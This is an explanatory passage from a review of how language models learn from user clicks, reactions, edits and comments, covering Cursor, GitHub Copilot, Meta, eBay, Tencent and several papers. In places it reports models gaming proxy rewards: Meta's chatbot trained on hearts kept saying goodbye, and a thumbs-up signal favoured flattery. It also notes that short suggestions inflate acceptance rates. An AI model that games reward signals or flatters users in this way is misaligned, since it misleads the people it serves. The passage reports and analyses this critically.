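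In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when its chance of being accepted, $p$, is above 25%. More generally, if an acceptance adds $a$ to the reward and a rejection subtracts $c$, the threshold is $c/(a+c)$. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $c$, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. With Cursor's values, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones.

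The ratio controls how talkative the model becomes. The table shows what an ideally trained model would do if the chances of acceptance were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Reward for acceptance, rejection | Threshold | Shown per 100 opportunities | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9, −0.1 | 10% | 90 | 49.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.75, −0.25 | 25% | 75 | 46.9 | 28.1 |
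| 0.5, −0.5 | 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

Moving from the first row to the third removes almost half of the rejected suggestions but few of the accepted ones. Moving to the next row removes more of the accepted ones. The familiar scheme of +1 and −1 has the same threshold as the last row, so a developer who picks those numbers for simplicity gets a model that makes rather few suggestions. Users never see these values, and the right ones depend on how much an interruption bothers them.

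Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code. Cursor used it to train a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative and the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users mainly got fewer unwanted ones. The post does not report whether the accepted code was better.

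A developer can also leave the model alone and filter its output. Jackson and colleagues cite Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If that model's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

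### Why the data must be fresh

The policy gradient is an average over the outputs that the current model would produce. After an update, the existing log covers the previous model's outputs, so it may contain thousands of verdicts on a kind of suggestion that the new model no longer makes and none on the kind it now tends to make. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Jackson and colleagues report that each release and round of data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

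In principle, developers can reuse old data by reweighting it. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain suggestion, the old verdict on it counts double. But in their 2020 overview of learning from logs, Kreutzer and colleagues explain that this works only if the old system tried a variety of outputs. Most deployed systems always show the output they rate most probable, so the log contains nothing about the alternatives. They also warn against updating a live system directly from user feedback, because some of it may be malicious or misleading. With its rapid cycle, Cursor accepts more of that risk in exchange for fresh data.

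### Learning from a log without pairs

A stored log poses another problem for preference learning, which needs pairs of outputs, because a log of approvals usually has only one output per request. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output. It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

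$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training minimises $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))]$ for a desirable output and $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))]$ for an undesirable one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how quickly it levels off, and $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved overall from its starting point. Raising a desirable output's probability helps only if the rise is greater than $z_0$.

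The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ work like Cursor's reward values. If people accept an output with probability $p$, the formulas imply that training makes that output more likely when $p$ exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. When the two totals are equal, the threshold equals the overall acceptance rate, so the method favours outputs that are accepted more often than average, much as subtracting a baseline does.

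In their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a widely used method that learns from pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO did better than DPO even after they discarded 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one output per request, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's outputs to reference answers in 63.1% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

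KTO also gives almost no weight to examples that are very hard for the model to fit. This helps if someone clicked the wrong button, but it can also discard correct feedback that is hard to learn from. The method has since spread to other uses, such as training reasoning models to be more factual in *MR-Align* (2025).

These experiments showed that a model can learn from unpaired labels if the labels are good. They leave open how well KTO works on real approvals, because the labels came from splitting up existing preference data. KTO also scores each output as a whole, so it does not solve the credit problem.

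### What GitHub counted as success

GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions. *The road to better completions* recounts that the company realised this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that closes a bracket is almost always right, and accepting it raises the rate as much as accepting a whole function.

GitHub also began to optimise for other measures, including accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. This measure excludes suggestions that people accept and then delete, but it favours longer ones. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced longer completions with too many comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments. The post describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but does not say that retained characters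 were the reward in that run. The model GitHub eventually released had 20% more retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

GitHub first trained the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code, on pull requests. These are finished changes that programmers submit for review, and they contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. That model was too cautious, but after a release in April 2025, users complained of too many suggestions. GitHub added examples with no edit and made the model suggest edits less often. The first three columns of figures in the table are GitHub's results for each release compared with the model then in use. The last column is calculated from those three, assuming the changes are relative.

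| 2025 release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

All three releases raised the acceptance rate, but only the first led people to accept more suggestions. The later gains came from showing fewer suggestions, as with Cursor. Some users wanted a model that makes suggestions immediately, while others preferred fewer suggestions, and no single threshold can satisfy both groups.

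By November 2026, clicks played a less direct part in Copilot's training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, describes a reward of 1 or 0 based on automatic checks and a language model grader. The team calibrated the grader using past acceptances and rejections. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent looked at cases where the grader disagreed with users and rewrote the grader's instructions. This reduced false negatives by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1% on the same examples. A grader can judge suggestions that no user has seen, but its mistakes directly affect the reward.

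The Microsoft team also found that the interface changed the number of dismissals. With the older display settings, the new model drew 12.2% more dismissals per user than the system it was replacing. In a separate experiment with adapted settings, it drew 10.1% fewer, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Clearer evidence came from a direct test in which the editor stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored. Dismissals fell by 22.4% with no change to the model. Training on raw dismissals would therefore have penalised the model for the editor's repetition.

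Companies also disagree about what counts as a "no". *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor, but not continuing to type. Cursor's description of its reward suggests a broader definition, in which any suggestion the user does not accept counts against the model.

### Hearts as a reward

Unlike pressing Tab, which puts code into a file, a reaction emoji only expresses an opinion. Meta has tested what happens when a model learns from these reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

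Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most users never react. They then trained a chatbot on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested two versions on real users.

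| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The side effects came from users' clicking habits. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models therefore tended to end conversations and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

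A later Meta team, working on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against using such signals as a direct reward (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The team found that users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team compared the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The share of positive labels also varied between kinds of conversation, so a reward model could score a reply by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply's quality.

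The team used the thumbs-up predictions only as an extra score for choosing which replies to train on and took its main reward from trained annotators. Its results also support Cursor's preference for fresh data. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised a measure of engagement by 10.6% compared with using prompts from earlier versions.

### Star ratings and searches on eBay

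Ratings can also fail by being close to random. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Users had rated 69,412 of the translated titles from one to five stars, and half had five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles, their scores had no correlation with the users' (−0.05). The annotators barely agreed with each other either, so the titles were hard to judge. Users may also have been rating the product, the picture or the sale.

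Training the translation system with star ratings as rewards lowered its BLEU score slightly, from 28.4 to 28.2. Shuffling the ratings at random gave the same result. Training on only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2. The system had improved by seeing more product titles, whatever their ratings.

The researchers then tried a signal from shoppers' behaviour. If someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, each word in the title that matched the search earned a reward. A shopper who typed "candado" for "lock" would train the system to use that word rather than "cerradura". Training with this reward reached a BLEU score of 34.5, only slightly above the 34.4 from training on all the same translations without it. The share of search words that appeared in the titles rose more clearly, from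 63.2% to 68.1%, though this is close to what the reward measured.

The signal from search behaviour worked better than star ratings here, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was because it came from people trying to find a product or because it gave credit to individual words, which a star rating cannot do.

### Cheap labels and the people who give them

The main argument for binary feedback is volume. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the assumption that yes-or-no labels are weaker than comparisons but so much cheaper and more plentiful that quantity can make up for it. Quantity does make up for random errors. With 10,000 responses, the margin of error on an acceptance rate is at most about one percentage point.

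Collecting more clicks does not correct errors that all point the same way. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that acceptance rose from 4.9% to 15.4% after developers added a delay before suggestions appeared. The two figures come from successive phases, so something else may have changed too. But if timing can move acceptance by ten percentage points, a hundred million clicks collected with the wrong timing will produce an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

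The other argument is that users, unlike annotators, have a stake in the result. This is most convincing when the click has consequences. A programmer who presses Tab has to live with the code, while someone who carelessly clicks a heart or five stars loses nothing. Cursor reports a better acceptance rate from training on Tab presses, while eBay's system learned nothing from stars and Meta's chatbot learned from hearts to say goodbye. These results fit the distinction, but no experiment has isolated the effect of having a stake, and the systems differ in many other ways. Having a stake also helps only with problems the user can see when they click. A bug in accepted code may surface a week later, long after Cursor has trained on the acceptance and GitHub has made its last check on retained characters, five minutes after the click.

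## What does a model learn from edits?

Edits give a developer more information than clicks do, and they are easy to collect because people correct drafts in order to use them. What a model learns from an edit depends on how thoroughly people edit and on which part of the edit the developer trains on.

### Three signals from one edit

Suppose an assistant writes a draft $y$ in response to a request $x$, and a person changes it to $y'$. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that this one edit provides data for all three fine-tuning methods: a target text, a preference pair, and the amount of editing, which a developer can use as a negative reward. The usual measure of that amount is edit distance, the smallest number of words a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn $y$ into $y'$. In the supplier email, changing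 15 May to 14 May gives an edit distance of one.

Supervised fine-tuning ignores the draft and raises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$, the log-probability of the edited text. Preference learning uses both texts. For each pair, DPO, the method that KTO's developers used for comparison, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y')-r(y)\,]\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

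Every word before the person's first change has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The words after the change mostly cancel out too. Training on the supplier email therefore mainly changes how the model handles the date, and has little effect on the name and order number, which were already correct.

To learn from cost, a developer first trains a model $f$ to predict how much editing a draft will need. Reinforcement learning then minimises

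$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The measure of how much the user edited is one number for the whole draft, so it has the same credit-assignment problem as a click, though it does distinguish a light edit from a complete rewrite.

### When each signal works best

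To compare the three methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a person turns $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_*$ be the ideal model, the one that best keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the original. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_*(y\mid x)}$$

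If the ideal model is nine times as likely to write the email with 14 May as with 15 May, people must change 15 to 14 nine times as often as they change 14 to 15. Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, a person has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning it into the best possible text in a single edit. Thorough editors have a high $\gamma$. If a draft contains an error that no editor notices, $\gamma$ is zero and the assumption fails.

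Under these assumptions, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write like people's edited texts, which may still fall short of the ideal. The paper proves that editing leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the original distance between the model and the ideal. That is at most a tenth when $\gamma = 0.9$, but up to nine-tenths when $\gamma = 0.1$, and collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't reduce the remaining distance.

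The result for preference learning does not depend on $\gamma$. Given enough edits, the model can get as close to the ideal as the developer likes, even if each person makes only a small improvement. But the logged pairs must cover the kinds of text the model might learn to write, and if they cover them poorly, the number of edits needed can be very large.

Learning from cost doesn't require the assumption about how people edit. It does best when the cost is a simple function of the draft and the original model already writes near-ideal texts fairly often. All three results are upper bounds on the error, so they suggest but don't prove which method will have the lowest error in a given case.

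### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues tested some of this on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails from notes. A language model, Qwen3 32B, played the user, with a hidden list of preferences for each kind of source, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list. A "weak" user edited each draft to satisfy only some of the preferences, picked at random each time. Both users had the same preferences and differed only in how thoroughly they edited.

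The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each set. They then had the strong user edit the trained models' output on 200 new tasks. The table shows the mean edit distance per word of draft, where lower is better. A score of 0.54 means 54 changes for every 100 words.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
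|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning reduced the amount of editing needed by over 40% when the model learned from strong users, but by almost nothing when it learned from weak ones. A weak user's final text still violates the preferences that the user didn't edit for, and the model learns to copy those violations along with the improvements.

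Preference learning didn't suffer from partial editing on either task, as the theory predicts. Its other results are harder to interpret. After training on strong users' summaries, it did worse than the untrained model, needing more than one change per word, which the theory does not explain. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and although the researchers cut off the repetition, some of the damage may have remained. With weak users' summaries, preference learning did better than supervised fine-tuning (0.83 against 0.93), but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and it disappeared when another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user during testing (0.78 against 0.77).

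Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result in machine translation, where preference learning on edits worked best after supervised fine-tuning on the same edits. But on emails from weak users, adding the losses was no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect they gave the two losses the wrong relative weight. They chose the weight by how well each model predicted held-out edits, and a model that predicts a weak user's edits well also predicts what that user leaves unfixed.

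The last row of the table comes from a method that trains several models, tries them all on live users and shifts towards the one whose output needs the least editing. Its results were never far from the best, though the combined loss did about as well on that measure. Misra and colleagues did not run the cost-based method because it was too hard to implement, so that part of their theory remains untested.

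### Screens that make editing easy or tedious

The same person can edit an email more thoroughly on a laptop than on a phone. With a keyboard and a large text box, they may fix the date, greeting and paragraph order. On a small screen, they may fix only the date before sending. A model trained on the pooled final texts as targets will learn from the phone edits that the original greeting and paragraph order were fine. Preference pairs from the phone are safer because they reward only what the person changed.

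Real screens could do more harm than the simulation suggests. The simulation's weak users skipped preferences at random, so over thousands of edits they still applied each one some of the time. People who find a screen tedious probably skip the same corrections every time. If moving a paragraph on a phone takes ten taps, hardly anyone will do it, and the target texts and preference pairs will contain almost no evidence that the order was wrong. But when people can easily change anything, they also rewrite text that was fine, as the translators did in correction mode.

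Doctors vary widely in how thoroughly they edit notes drafted by AI. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study with editing figures for 960 notes, doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects the drafts. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology, where the drafts may have been worse. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, found a similar split. Of the 141 who used such tools, 41% corrected nearly all their notes and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. A model trained on everyone's final notes would learn from both groups as if they had been equally careful.

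### Small improvements can be enough

The idea that a learner can make do with slight improvements is older than today's language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems such as search engines and translation tools, whose users seldom supply the best possible answer but often supply a better one. They assume that an output $y$ has a usefulness $U(x,y)$ that the system never observes. The user's version $\bar y$ must close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the output and the best possible one, $y^*$:

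$$U(x,\bar y)-U(x,y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,[\,U(x,y^*)-U(x,y)\,]-\xi$$

The term $\xi$ is an allowance for edits that fall short of this. Their basic algorithm describes each output by a list of numerical features. After every round it adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts those of its own output, so anything the user left alone cancels out, much as in DPO. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after $T$ rounds the average loss of usefulness is at most

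$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the features and $w_*$ holds the user's true weights. If every edit meets the condition, the first term is zero and the loss shrinks towards zero, however small $\alpha$ is. Small edits slow things down, though. If people close half as much of the gap each time, the system needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Edits that regularly fall short of the condition are a more serious problem, because the first term then stays the same size however many rounds there are.

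To test whether ordinary behaviour meets the condition, the researchers used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and asked five assessors to rank the results by relevance. By these rankings, the new list was better than the one the student saw for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks were informative even though about a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order and another third saw the top two swapped; this held in all three groups. The clicks were therefore usable evidence of what the students would have preferred, although nobody had asked them for feedback.

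*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured success by how much effort the experts needed. Both papers' guarantees concern learners far simpler than a language model, so they are at most a guide to how language models learn. Both papers are consistent with Misra and colleagues' view that an incomplete edit is more useful as a comparison than as an answer to imitate.

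### Recovering the final code

Tencent has tried the opposite approach, training on final texts alone, in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with over 10,000 daily users. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the assistant's code suggestions this way. The system logs the code before and after the cursor each time the editor requests a suggestion, about 273 times per user per day. It uses these two blocks as anchors and tracks what appears between them, whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it, or ignores it and types something else. When the programmer starts editing another file or alters one of the anchors, the system takes whatever is between them as the final code.

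This recovers a target text even when a button would have recorded only a rejection or nothing at all. But the final code may run to many more lines than a useful suggestion would contain, so a second language model cuts it down to the next logical unit, such as one line or one function call, which a programmer can check in seconds. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Tencent then used supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 of these examples, with one example of staying silent for every ten that contained code.

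Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, whose code was not in the training data, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff.

Dong and colleagues describe the acceptance rate as "un-gamifiable", which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's experience. Tencent's method shortened the targets and taught the model when not to make a suggestion, and both changes can raise acceptance without better code. The share of code written by the assistant rose from 35.2% to 38.3% among Tencent's programmers, a relative increase of 9%, compared with 39% for the acceptance rate. The gap suggests that the new model made fewer or shorter suggestions, though Dong and colleagues do not report how many it showed. The 9% increase is probably the better guide to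 how much more useful the assistant became.

In Misra and colleagues' terms, programmers are strong editors because their code has to run, so supervised fine-tuning should work well here. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick hack that the programmer means to replace later. The recording also ends early when a programmer leaves a function half-written to change another file, and the automatic checks have to catch the fragment.

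### Edits stay close to the draft

People who edit a draft start from its wording, so the result reflects the model that wrote it as well as the person's own preferences. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) measured this at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of older translation systems. It compared 24,220 edited Hindi translations with the old system's drafts and with the output of a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. The edited text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and to the new model's version in 23.7%, and the rest were ties. Nobody translated the same sentences from scratch for comparison, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the resemblance came from editing.

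This becomes a problem when a developer uses old edits to train a better model. The edited text may have the style the company wants but be worse in other respects than what the new model already writes. When Dhaipule and colleagues fine-tuned the new model on the edits, the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. With DPO, the share fell by 0.4 points.

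The researchers then designed a training method for this situation, also called StalePO. It lowers the probability of both the old draft and the edited version, but lowers the draft's more, and it penalises any fall in the probability of the new model's own translation. The model learns from what the translators changed without learning to imitate the edited version. The share of translations passing every check rose by 14.9 percentage points according to an AI judge, and by 13.8 according to professional translators who reviewed a subset. Style and fluency improved, while accuracy fell somewhat.

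Ranking these models by their similarity to the edited texts almost reverses the order. On BLEU, which measures word overlap, the model that had copied the edits scored 8.4 points higher than the untrained one, and the StalePO model scored lowest of all. A developer who judged the models by how closely they matched past edits would have discarded the best one.

### Unread words and outside knowledge

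Unchanged words can mislead a model too. In the study of 960 clinical notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited, and nobody can tell from the log which of these they had read. Misra and colleagues treat such a draft as an edit and give it a score of zero, the best possible. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce the whole draft, while preference learning would teach it nothing, because the draft and the final text are identical.

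In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each worked from that draft. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. If a hospital trained a model on that physician's note as a target text, it would reward the model for inventing treatments.

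Physicians also add true facts that the model had no way of knowing, such as a test result that came in later. This is the same problem as the date that was only in the person's calendar, and it is common. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical visits and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support.

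Real edits of this kind are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a public test set. They had GPT-5.5 edit AI-written hospital summaries, taking the facts it added from clinicians' summaries. They then fine-tuned three small models on the results. All three produced summaries closer to the clinicians' but made more unsupported statements. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and another only from 2.32 to 2.14.

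The researchers then had GPT-5.5 find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries from the trained and original models for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the original's for nine. The filter agreed with clinicians on only about 78% of a sample of edits. It also requires everything the model was given when it wrote the draft, so a log of drafts and final texts is not enough.

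### One word against forty

Edit distance measures how much text a person changed, not how much the change mattered. Suppose a company wants to tell a supplier that it will not renew a contract, and an assistant writes two drafts. The first says "we will renew the contract", so the person inserts "not". The second has the right meaning, but the person prefers a different layout and moves a 20-word sentence from the end to the beginning. Edit distance counts one word changed in the first draft and 40 in the second, because it treats the move as 20 deletions and 20 insertions.

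| Draft | Words changed | Cost per word | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning, good layout | 1 | 0.01 | +0.24 |
| Right meaning, different layout | 40 | 0.50 | −0.24 |

If the developer rewards the model more when the user edits less, a policy gradient method makes the first draft more likely and the second less likely. The model learns to promise a renewal that the company doesn't want. GitHub's count of retained characters has the same weakness.

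The other two signals work better in this case. Both final texts are correct, so supervised fine-tuning has good targets, although "not" is just one of 81 words in the first. The two texts in the first draft's preference pair are identical up to the missing word, so DPO pushes the model towards including it. But developers who avoid edit distance in training may still use it to judge the result. Misra and colleagues score their experiment by edit distance, and their last method also uses it to choose among models. A model could do well on both measures while making serious mistakes that take only a short edit to fix.

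### Turning edits into a written description

Another way to use an edit is to work out why the person made it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model write down the preference behind each edit. They call the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER, which doesn't change the model's weights and so avoids the expense of fine-tuning a separate model for every user. They also created the two writing tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted.

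For each new request, CIPHER looks up the most similar past requests and the preferences it stored for them. It has the language model merge these preferences into one description, adds the description to the prompt and generates a draft. If the user then edits the draft heavily, CIPHER has the model infer a preference that would explain the changes and stores it. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used.

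Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of each task with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The best version of CIPHER cut total edit distance by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. An assistant that knew the user's true preferences would have cut it by 86% and 94%. Matching preferences to the type of request was essential. Methods that inferred one set of preferences for all requests increased editing on summaries by 20% to 35%, because the user wanted bullet points for some sources and a children's story for others. In a small test, three people edited drafts to fit assigned preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from an assistant that knew the preferences.

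CIPHER also relies on edit distance, because it looks for an explanation only when an edit exceeds a set size. If that threshold is one word and a user changes "Dear" to "Hi" in every email, CIPHER will treat each correction as confirmation that its description of the user's preferences was right.

The descriptions can be wrong in other ways. Near the end of one run, CIPHER's description for summaries of research papers included bullet points with emojis. The simulated user wanted emojis but had asked for the style of a tweet, not bullet points. Because the description is in plain English, a real user could read it and delete the mention of bullet points. They could not do this if the model had learned the same mistake through fine-tuning.

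## Do written reasons improve what is learned?

CIPHER has to infer why a person changed a draft, but people can also state their reasons. Models learn more from scores and comments together than from scores alone in most experiments that compare the two. However, language models or automatic tests generated nearly all of those comments, so it is less certain how much developers would gain from reasons typed by busy users.

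A written reason can show what was wrong and how widely the correction applies. If a person rejects the supplier email with the comment "wrong date", the model can learn that the problem was the date and not the order number, but not how widely to apply the correction. "It's 14 May" fixes one email, while "take delivery dates from the supplier's latest message" applies to every email of this kind. An edit from 15 to 14 shows where the error is but not the rule for avoiding it, and a click to reject the email shows neither the error nor the rule.

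Even marking where an error is, without explaining it, can help a model correct it. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), professional translators clicked on the wrong words in translations by Llama 13B, a small open model. The researchers then asked Llama to correct its work. With the marks in its prompt, Llama changed 14.8% of the marked words, compared with 7.3% without them. In a manual check of 100 sentences, the share of correct fixes rose from 32% to 67%. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, gained little from the marks because it already changed 76.7% of those words without them. The experiment did not train either model.

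### Revising the output, then training on it

One way to train on a comment is to turn it into a target text. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), researchers wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A language model used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary, and software picked the revision most similar to the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

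Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the revisions used the comments is clearer. 72% of revisions included at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing it.

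A larger study by the same group, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators to describe the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries in their own words. Picking the revision most similar to the comment now worked no better than picking at random, probably because the many annotators phrased their comments differently. Asking a language model whether each revision had used the comment worked better. Combining comments with comparisons produced better summaries than either kind of feedback alone. A model trained on comments wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on comparisons chose one. Judges preferred the chosen summaries to good human-written ones 50.8% of the time.

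This method depends on the model's ability to revise. In a test that asked models to remove certain words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smaller ones less than 9%. As with supervised fine-tuning on edits, the model also learns to copy the parts of the revision that are unrelated to the comment.

### A teacher that has read the comment

Self-distillation uses the comment without producing a revision. The same model plays two roles, a student that sees only the request and a teacher that also sees the comment. The teacher goes through the student's draft word by word and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train the student to minimise

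$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $f$ is the comment and $y_{<t}$ is the student's draft up to position $t$. The first distribution gives the student's probabilities for the next token, and the second gives the teacher's. KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The "stopgrad" operator keeps the teacher fixed during each update. Without it, training could also reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the comment.

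Each possible token gets its own push, which depends on the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the request includes the supplier's message and the comment is "use the date in the supplier's message". The probabilities might look like this:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order number | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "15" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
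| "14" | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |

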